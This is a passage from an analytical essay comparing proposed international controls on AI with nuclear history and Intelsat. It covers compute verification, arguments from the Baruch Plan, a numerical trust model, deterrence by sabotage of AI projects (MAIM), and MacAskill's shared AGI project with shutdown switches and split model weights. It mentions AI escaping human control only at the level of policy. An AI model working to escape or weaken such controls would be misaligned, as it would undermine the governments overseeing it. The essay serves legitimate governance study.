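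At declared sites, inspectors would need to be able to tell what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One method would need special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides had checked. These forecasts concern equipment that nobody has yet installed on this scale, but they are more hopeful than anything the consultants of 1946 wrote about inspecting reactors.

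Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster, such as 17 H100s in a warehouse, would be a violation whatever its purpose, as a national uranium mine would have been under the consultants' plan. For declared clusters, however, inspectors would have to judge how the owner was using them. The consultants would have put an international body in charge of such data centres, but Scher and colleagues would rather keep today's AI services running under their present owners.

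Another difference is that people can copy a trained model, so a thief would need to steal it only once, whereas a government would have to divert more uranium for each bomb. MAGIC would also face this problem. Scher and colleagues reply that countries must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, which they consider a strong reason not to wait. In August 2025 they thought existing models could not do much to advance AI research on their own. If that is no longer true, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive and may not be possible. AI has improved a lot since then, so governments would need to reassess what models can do before relying on limits that apply only to training.

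Better algorithms pose the biggest problem for the comparison, because they reduce the compute needed for a dangerous AI. Physics sets a minimum for the uranium in a bomb, but nobody knows how little compute would be enough. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that algorithms could still improve a lot. Like the Atomic Development Authority, MIRI's Technical Body would have to keep revising the boundary between safe and dangerous work. But it might have to do so every year, and it could keep up only if the research ban worked well enough.

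Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by closing the chip factories and destroying the chips. A country that later broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give the others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose AI services it already uses and because they think monitoring can work. Keeping the chips would give other countries much less warning than the twelve months that Baruch thought might follow the seizure of an atomic plant. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in three days, though with the algorithms of 2025 a run of that size would still be far from superintelligence.

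## The argument that 1946 shows such control cannot be negotiated

Even if inspectors could find and watch every AI chip, the United States and China would first have to sign a treaty that let them in. Sceptics doubt that they will, and some point to 1946, when the only country with atomic bombs offered to give them up and its main rival still refused. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

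1. The leading country will not give up its advantage until controls on everyone else are working.
2. The country behind it will not accept controls that freeze it in second place.
3. Neither country can trust the other to carry out steps that the agreement leaves for later.

Sceptics conclude that two rivals can never agree on who goes first, so nobody can negotiate international control of a technology that might decide the balance of power.

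The 1946 talks fit these premises well. Baruch and Gromyko each proposed a sequence of steps in which the other's country took the first risk. But it isn't clear that this dispute caused the talks to fail, since Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough.

The conclusion also claims more than the premises support. Countries that distrust each other can sometimes split a large exchange into small ones, so that neither loses much if the other stops halfway. In 1946 the United States could have offered to stop making bombs, while keeping the few it had, in return for a first survey of Soviet uranium. Stalin might well have refused that too, but the three premises don't rule out such a deal.

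The premise about second place is also too broad. Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that almost every country without nuclear weapons in 1968 joined the NPT and remained without them. Only four, by Baker's count, built them after staying outside the treaty or leaving it. The members accepted second place and inspections, but few of them had any prospect of matching a superpower, and many had a superpower's protection. The premise is more plausible for a country that thinks it can catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and China probably does now.

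### Never, or not on these terms

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, comes closest to saying that no agreement with China would ever work. It argues that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In its view, Beijing would sign intending to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms control. NIPP adds that China is behind in the most important models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

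The scenario NIPP fears is nearly the reverse of what happened in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the controls, whereas NIPP expects the country that is behind to sign gladly. If NIPP is right, the American government should refuse. Gromyko's draft is a better precedent for this worry than the failure of Baruch's plan, because it would have bound the United States at once and left Soviet compliance largely to trust.

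NIPP's examples also leave out part of the record. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, but destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that did. Its cheating is therefore partly an argument for inspection. Versailles weakens that argument, because Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and the German army still evaded them.

A second paper from July 2026, NIPP (2026), treats politics as a bigger obstacle than cheating. It sees a technology race as one part of a contest between the United States and China, which want fundamentally different world orders. Their differences are a good reason to expect hard bargaining, but American and Soviet aims were at least as far apart in 1968, when both governments signed the NPT.

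Other sceptics object mainly to the scale of what Baruch proposed. Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), which also appeared on LessWrong, suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than an agency with partial, targeted powers. The IAEA, the obvious example of such an agency, was created eleven years after Baruch's speech. But it had much less to enforce, so its creation does not show that a limited agency could do what the Authority was supposed to do.

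In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) of RAND suggests that a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that people can monitor. Training a frontier model meets these conditions fairly well today. Running a stolen copy takes far fewer resources, so the same treaty might work for training but fail to control the use of stolen models.

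### RAND's case for "not yet"

The RAND report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux, Smith, Geist and Dion, 2025) attributes Moscow's rejection of the Baruch Plan to fear of lasting American dominance, and contrasts the plan with the more successful NPT. According to Hatz's summary of the report, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading.

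Mutual vulnerability means that each side could devastate the other even after suffering an attack. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so a treaty that began with controls on everyone else would have preserved its advantage over the Soviet Union for a time. By 1968 neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, and neither had to overtake the other before it could safely negotiate.

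Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and of what they would gain by holding back together. On this view, an agreement could still be reached later, and governments can work out in the meantime what a stable balance in AI would look like.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the NPT avoided the question of who disarms first by letting both superpowers keep their weapons and asking other countries to go without. The later American–Soviet agreements on strategic arsenals, which the Hoover Institution (2026) lists alongside the bans on nuclear tests, are better evidence that mutual vulnerability can lead rivals to limit themselves. But even those agreements left each side with enough weapons to destroy the other, whereas a treaty to stop superintelligence would require both sides to go without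 it entirely.

Fear that other countries would acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered as much as vulnerability. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have them by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost fell. The two superpowers foresaw this and became tacit partners, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. If a shared worry about third parties was enough for the NPT, Washington and Beijing might agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states well before they agree on any limits for themselves.

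AI stability is hard to define. Nuclear planners could at least ask how many missiles would survive a first strike. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI grows continuously, while acquiring a first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once. If so, no single event would show both governments that they had become vulnerable to each other, and they might disagree for years about whether they had.

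The political scientist James Fearon argues in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers are already vulnerable to one another and that AGI will not change this. He thinks countermeasures could defeat AI-assisted attempts to find submarines or build a perfect missile defence. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear deterrent, so it could take more risks with an agreement but would also have less need of one.

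### How much trust an agreement would need

Some invented numbers help to show where "never" and "not yet" part company. Suppose that the country behind has to choose between joint control and carrying on with its own AI programme. Let C be the value of joint control if the leader complies too, S the value of being stopped alone while the leader carries on in secret, and A the value of refusing the deal and continuing. If the country thinks the leader will comply with probability q, it accepts when

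qC + (1 − q)S > A

so q has to exceed (A − S) ÷ (C − S).

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, C is 70, S is 0 and A is 50. To accept, the country then has to be more than 71% confident that the leader will keep its word, and Stalin almost certainly had much less confidence than that in the United States. If the country's government comes to believe that AI could escape everyone's control, and this lowers A, the value of continuing, to 30, it could accept if it were more than 43% confident.

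The leader applies the same rule, with q now the probability it assigns to the country behind complying. It has more to gain from continuing, so suppose A is 65. It then needs to be 93% confident that the other side would comply. If shared danger lowers A to 40, 57% is enough. But if A is 75, the leader will refuse even when it is certain of compliance, because continuing is worth more to it than joint control.

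| Country | C | S | A | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 70 | 0 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Follower that fears losing control of AI | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Leader | 70 | 0 | 65 | 0.93 |
| Leader that fears losing control of AI | 70 | 0 | 40 | 0.57 |
| Leader that expects to win safely | 70 | 0 | 75 | No amount is enough |

A sceptic who says such control can never be negotiated has to believe that at least one country will always value continuing more than control, or that trust will always stay too low, which is roughly NIPP's view of China. Boudreaux and colleagues need only believe that the values of these variables are wrong at present. People who object to Baruch's terms think a different treaty could raise C or S. The three premises about leaders, followers and trust do not establish which of these views is true, and 1946 provides only one set of values.

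Governments can also get the values wrong. General Groves overestimated the American lead, which made continuing look far more attractive to Washington than it was. Had Truman believed Bush and Conant's much shorter estimate, he would have had more reason to compromise, though Stalin might still have refused. The size of the American lead in AI today matters for the same reason.

How much China values continuing is also in dispute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think the story of a race comes mostly from Americans and could provoke a real one. If they are right, Beijing values continuing less than many sceptics assume, but it could come to value it more if Washington behaves as though a race were under way.

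Warning that AI is extremely dangerous could help or hurt the talks, depending on which danger people have in mind. Fear of losing control of AI makes continuing less attractive to both countries. It may also increase trust, because each can see that the other has less to gain by cheating. Fear of a rival's superintelligence makes agreement harder, because it makes being stopped alone a disaster. If S falls to −50 for the follower, while C stays at 70 and A at 50, the trust the follower needs rises from 71% to 83%.

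*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that runaway AI might one day worry leaders even more than nuclear annihilation did during the Cold War. Such worry would favour agreement. But Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are currently likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it.

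The order of the steps also affects required trust and actual confidence. A leader that keeps its advantage until the end loses less if it is cheated. With S at 40, its required trust falls from 93% to 83%. But the follower must then trust a promise that is due later, so its actual confidence probably falls. Gromyko's order would have had the opposite effect. Neither Baruch's nor Gromyko's proposal removed the risk, so small reciprocal steps seem more promising than a better argument about who should go first.

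This crude model treats each government as one person with stable preferences, and it sets the value of continuing without accounting for what the other country does next. It is useful because it shows that "cannot be negotiated" is a claim about quantities that nobody has measured.

### When inspection exposes secrets

Inspection is the usual way to increase trust, but inspectors may learn things that a country needs to hide for other reasons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy.

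If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine a site closely to detect a violation. If the technology is also part of many other military and civilian activities, inspectors will also learn a great deal about those activities. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be hardest when both conditions hold, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much.

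AI fits this difficult combination fairly well because companies and armed forces increasingly use the same chips and systems. An inspector who reads a company's training code to check for banned methods may also learn its best legal methods.

If inspection raises the follower's trust in the leader from 60% to 80%, but the exposed secrets lower the value of control from 70 to 60, the follower still refuses because it now needs 83% trust. If the exposed secrets lower the value only to 65, it needs 77% and accepts. Making inspection slightly less revealing could therefore do more to secure agreement than making it slightly better at detecting violations.

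Nuclear history offers some support for this. Baker points out that seismic sensors can detect a nuclear test from far away, so a government can verify a test ban without sending anyone into a laboratory. Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 study Hatz also reviews, found that even cooperation on nuclear safety required a high degree of trust when the technology was complex, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Hickey, in another study Hatz reviews, draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

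Baker is more hopeful than most about AI, and thinks the difficulties of inspection might shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before. This would require inspectors to concentrate on hardware such as chips, and governments to develop the methods in advance. Counting chips gives away far fewer secrets than reading code, but it is also weaker evidence of compliance.

### Winning first and offering terms afterwards

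Some people who doubt that rivals can agree as equals want the United States to win the AI race and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. As Rendall and colleagues describe the plan, the United States would compete fiercely to stay ahead and could then use part of its lead for safety, for instance by doing more work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," Aschenbrenner wrote. Washington would oversee an international safety regime for superintelligence from this position of strength.

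The United States tried a similar approach with the atomic bomb in 1946 but failed to persuade the Soviet Union to accept it. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on superintelligence giving a much larger advantage than the bomb did. That is possible, because a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals altogether.

In the earlier example, a decisive American victory might reduce the value of continuing for China from 50 to 10. China would then accept joint control if it had only 14% confidence in the United States. But the United States would set the terms, and if they made control worth only 20 to China, China would need 50% confidence. The United States would also have less reason than ever to offer a fair deal, since it would already have what it wanted, so the plan replaces mutual trust with a hope that the American government would be generous.

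Rendall and colleagues also object that China might start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence. Even if it didn't, Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States, even though Aschenbrenner wanted to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. The plan also depends on the winner caring about safety. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global dominance in AI.

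The lead might also be too short to be useful. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, in a 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, cites the Soviet spying there to argue that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time for safety work before it had to advance again.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same pessimism. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop the competition, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. They propose that countries deter each other from trying to win by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call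 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

A rival would have a motive to sabotage a state's AI project whether or not that state could control its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it could let the state threaten the survival of every other state. The rival's options range from covertly spoiling a training run to cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

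This scheme is attractive because it needs no treaty and very little trust. It might also make a treaty easier to reach. If the follower in the earlier example expects a 40% chance that someone will wreck its project and leave it with nothing, continuing is worth 30 instead of 50, and the trust it needs falls from 71% to 43%. Being able to sabotage a leader that cheated would also make stopping alone less harmful to the follower. If S were 20, the follower would need only 20% trust. MAIM would then supply something like the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues think made the NPT possible.

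All of this depends on whether the threat is believable, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. Bombing data centres might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a project that looks harmless from outside. They allow that a government might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

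A government would also need to know when to act, and experts often misjudge what AI systems can do. If one side thinks a project has crossed a line and the other sincerely disagrees, a threat meant to prevent a crisis could start one. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks as a manageable technical task, but defining thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rival projects as open-ended problems with no permanent solution.

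"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes keeping MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) stable by measures that include telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate, building AI facilities far from cities, and making data centres more transparent. Governments could take some of these steps alone. But a country that opens its data centres to a rival may expose secrets as well as show compliance, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, and it would want the rival to open its own data centres in return. Without such access, each side would have to rely on spies. Deterrence by sabotage therefore brings back some of the inspection that sceptics thought nobody could negotiate.

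Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that all states have an interest in keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and that governments could track chips much as they have tracked nuclear material. Such cooperation would be close to the bargain that the superpowers reached in the 1960s.

### Sharing safety research without a treaty

Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international AI monopoly to meet some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. But they don't conclude that countries should race. They recommend research on AI safety, jointly if possible and alone if not, and bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on the subject.

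The sceptics' three premises are much weaker here. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to prevent this has a selfish reason to share the method. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States didn't need to trust Moscow to benefit, because a Soviet weapon that no rogue officer could fire was safer for Americans too.

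Sharing safety methods is risky because some of them may reveal how a country's best systems work, which is the difficulty Ding found with complex nuclear technology. Giving a rival a good safety method could also lead both countries to move faster. Stafford and colleagues, whose 2022 model of a technology race Hatz reviews, found that investment in safety can increase the overall danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

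## Intelsat as an alternative model

If countries shared only safety research, each would still run its own AI programme. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, look for a way to share some control as well, while letting the United States keep most of it. Their model is Intelsat, through which the United States and its allies jointly owned the first global communications satellite system.

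Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a jointly owned business is a natural precedent because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. It compares Intelsat with CERN and the Manhattan Project but claims only that Intelsat is a useful addition to those models, and it leaves open whether an international AGI project is a good idea. Its main text does not discuss the Baruch Plan, but the argument also applies to the plan, whose Atomic Development Authority was meant to keep a weapon out of national hands, while Intelsat was meant to sell telephone and television links.

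### Why the United States shared its satellites

In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win. The next month he announced plans for a moon landing and a global satellite system.

AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, could have built a satellite system alone, and told regulators in 1960 that it planned to. But its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have linked America with Europe, while the government wanted to reach developing countries before they turned communist. The armed forces also preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. According to Forethought, the government committed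 to an international system before other governments had pressed for one, and with little idea of how it would work.

In 1962 Congress passed a law creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. According to its own anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978), the company began in February 1963 with a mandate to build a global system together with other countries.

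The American negotiators kept the talks small and avoided the United Nations, where they feared the Soviet Union would cause delays and poorer countries would demand one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. The two sides, along with Canada, Japan and Australia, reached interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after the American law.

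### What members paid for and what they got

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) sets out the interim terms. Members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions to an estimated cost of $200 million, and voted in the same proportion. Negotiators based each member's share on forecasts of telephone traffic, including very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

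Comsat's quota was 61%, so it owed $122 million. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Everyone's quota would shrink as more countries joined, but the newcomers together could have no more than 17%. The American share could therefore fall only to 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, probably by mistake, since that figure would have let the United States lose its majority.)

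Comsat, the American member, could win an ordinary vote by itself, as long as members with another 8.5% of the votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision required more support, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite. On these, the members in favour needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat, the largest member, had. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so Comsat also needed some European votes. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, and Comsat could win with those three countries even if all of Europe voted against it. In practice the members decided most things unanimously.

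Comsat also managed the system. In exchange for their money, the other members got satellite service, a return on their investment and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could bid for contracts, though a country's quota counted only when bids were equally good. Members could also use the inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. The agreement excluded anything related to rockets. Because a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a nuclear warhead, the United States shared the commercial technology but kept the rocket technology, the most dangerous part, to itself.

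### How the American share fell

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the interim agreement committed everyone to negotiate a permanent one. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position later. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, and was willing to give up influence afterwards.

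Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Negotiations on the permanent agreements began that year and took more than two years. The agreements, which came into force in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979, and members got a procedure for setting up their own regional systems. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), which contains the permanent text, tied each member's investment to its actual use and set the same rate for everyone for the same kind of service.

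The United States could have prevented this, because the new agreement needed the approval of members with two-thirds of the old quotas, and Comsat alone had more than half. Without that approval, the interim terms would have stayed in force. But the United States kept its promise and gave up its majority, which is probably the best evidence that Intelsat offers for a similar AGI project. However, the United States had already won the prestige it wanted and chosen the type of satellite, so it lost fairly little by keeping the promise.

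Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It faced competition from regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut its prices, and because it had to charge everyone the same, developing countries paid less too. Rich members lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court poorer countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

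### MacAskill's design for an AGI project

MacAskill turned this precedent into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a short draft treaty. He expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't currently plan to develop the idea further. He wants a plan to exist in case an event suddenly changes what politicians will accept.

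Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to chipmaking. Other countries and large companies could join later by buying shares. MacAskill admits this is unfair to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only way to get any real international control.

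The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Countries that follow the project's rules would get 10%, whether or not they join. Half of that would be divided equally among them and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals would get profits but no votes.

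A simple majority would be enough for most decisions, so the United States could run the project from day to day. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model and whether to publish it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would also have to agree on limits to the goals and values that developers give the AI, for instance to stop them from making it loyal to one country or one person.

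Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its permission. That is a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, so companies could keep developing fairly large models. To get permission for a larger one, a developer would have to show inspectors that it wasn't training the model to automate AI research. This could be hard to judge, because a model that is very good at programming will probably also be useful for AI research.

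Intelsat had a version of this ban. In 1965 the American government prohibited the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States. The prohibition was effective until Ariane, which first flew in 1979, gave Western Europe a rocket that could put such satellites into geostationary orbit.

The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to get far enough ahead of its competitors that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

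Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over once it had AGI. In a footnote to a second version of the plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse. He mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States would then keep its own chips in any dispute, so the threat of a shutdown would be much weaker.

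The founders would also divide control of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six if there were nine. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can restore it, while any fewer reveal nothing about it. Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of those computers would be in the United States.

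### When the American majority decides

Suppose the project has trained a new model, and the United States wants to buy more chips and release the model to the public. Buying chips is an ordinary decision, so the American 52% of the votes is enough. Releasing the model is a major decision, which needs at least 66.7% of the votes and the support of at least six of the nine founders.

For simplicity, assume that the eight other founders hold equal shares of just under 1.9% each and that countries have bought all the shares for sale.

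| Countries in favour | Votes (%) | Founders | Buying chips | Releasing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4 | 6 | Passes | Fails by 5.3 points |
| All nine founders | 67 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85 | 1 | Passes | Fails for lack of founders |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | 8 | Fails | Fails |

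The eight founders together have barely enough votes to release the model. If any one of them refuses, the others have 65.1% and need outside support. No one can release the model if the United States opposes it. The allies have about as much influence as they did in 1964, when the United States needed about 32% of everyone else's votes for an important decision. Under MacAskill's plan, it would need about 31%.

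The draft treaty gives the allies less power than the plan it accompanies. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the plan's requirement that the founders agree separately. The United States could then ignore all eight of its partners and release the model with the support of countries that had bought shares later.

At the start, the United States might not need even those votes. Before the project sells any of the 23%, the other shares total 77%. If only these count, the United States has 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of the vote, which is more than two-thirds. The same would happen if companies bought all of the 23%, since they would have no votes. The plan does not specify how to count shares without votes, so most of the allies' protection depends on the rule about founders, which a final treaty would have to include.

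### Selling influence instead of surrendering control

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions". This reverses Baruch's approach of surrendering the American monopoly to an international body that the Soviet Union also had to accept. MacAskill would have the United States keep a majority of the shares and sell the rest, first to countries it already trusts, so the project could start without any rival's consent.

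This makes the plan much easier for the United States to accept. The United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate the world, and secure its supply of chips. The allies have leverage because they could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, whereas the United States did not depend on Europe in this way in 1964. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes a similar allied project, notes that many of the steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has at least six manufacturers.

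MacAskill admits threats of this kind sound unlikely today. He thinks they would be more plausible if governments believed AGI was close and that a country without it might lose all its power. But American leaders would then also have a stronger reason to keep AGI to themselves. He thinks it more likely that they will continue to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case the main attraction would be sharing the cost.

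As with Baruch's plan, it would be hard to persuade a rival to accept second place. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would insist on excluding it. China could join later, but even if it bought every share for sale, it would have only about 24% of the votes, and it would need more than a third to block a major decision. If it stayed outside but followed the rules, it would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training frontier models, members would stop trading AI and AI-made products with it.

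These terms are better than a bare demand to stop, and trade sanctions might hurt China. But China would have to trust a promise from a group with an enormous advantage over it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an allied project that also leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. Both plans postpone the hardest negotiation in the hope that the allies will be in a stronger position by then.

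MacAskill also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for its chip factories. Intelsat faced a similar problem. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, Taiwan's government, which belonged to Intelsat as the Republic of China, withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined the following August. This suggests that Beijing might join an American-led organisation once the question of Taiwan is settled, though Intelsat ran a telephone network and Beijing might treat an AI project differently. But excluding Taiwan would deny founding status to the project's most important supplier, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

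### Differences between satellites and AGI

Communications satellites had military uses, but they could not win a war on their own. AGI might give its owner a decisive advantage, and the United States would then have much more to lose by sharing it. Forethought accepts that AGI will matter more militarily than satellites did. It suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes countries, or giving full technical access only to the founding members. It also hopes that AI could monitor how members use the models, and that defensive uses might arrive before offensive ones.

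Limiting membership would reduce the number of countries that the United States has to trust, but it wouldn't separate the civilian technology from the weapon. Intelsat did that by not sharing rockets. Armed forces also set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat could sell telephone links without running a military network. An AGI model that a company uses to design medicines might also be able to plan cyberattacks, so the project would have to control what every customer did with it.

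Forethought expects the much larger profits from AGI to make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. That is a good reason for an ally to join on poor terms, but a weaker one for the United States to offer a share, since the share it gave up would also be worth more.

The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat's early system, although the agreement was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so votes based on international traffic would have given the country little influence. In 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, with eight other socialist countries. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* also described the organisation as open. In Forethought's view, Intersputnik stayed too small to prevent Intelsat from achieving its aims.

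That is true of satellites, where a small competitor took away a few customers. A small rival AGI project might lose control of a dangerous system or help its government build new weapons, so Intelsat's success does not show that an AGI project could safely leave a rival outside. MacAskill replies that the project's larger training runs would keep it well ahead, while the benefits and trade restrictions would give outsiders a reason to stop. He lists the risk of a race or conflict with China as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a UN-led project, which he considers less feasible.

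The technology might also leak through members that left, as it might from MAGIC. Intelsat let members withdraw on three months' notice and gave them a great deal of technical data. Doing the same with AGI would be reckless. Forethought's researchers reply that the project could share much less than Intelsat did, require strong security from its contractors and admit few members at first. They also argue that a country with a stake in the project has less reason to build its own AI, and that some spread of the technology might be good because it would keep any one country from becoming too powerful. This last argument is hard to reconcile with a ban on frontier training elsewhere unless members can agree on which abilities are safe to share.

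Like Intelsat's first agreements, MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Europeans could accept a delay in 1964 because they expected to catch up. But if AGI speeds up its own development, the United States could have a much larger lead after five years and might see no reason to renegotiate. Forethought recognises that a growing lead could make the Americans less willing to trade away later influence. The shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to protect the allies in that case, so the plan would lose much of its value to them if Washington refused either.

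MacAskill himself has become less sure that the project is desirable. In Forethought's version with footnotes, he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own research only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment because they want to sell reliable products. A slow international bureaucracy with a monopoly would then be harder to justify than private companies under good regulation. Bostrom has also criticised the Intelsat model, and has explored shared ownership of the companies instead.

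## CERN, ITER and shared ownership of companies as alternative models

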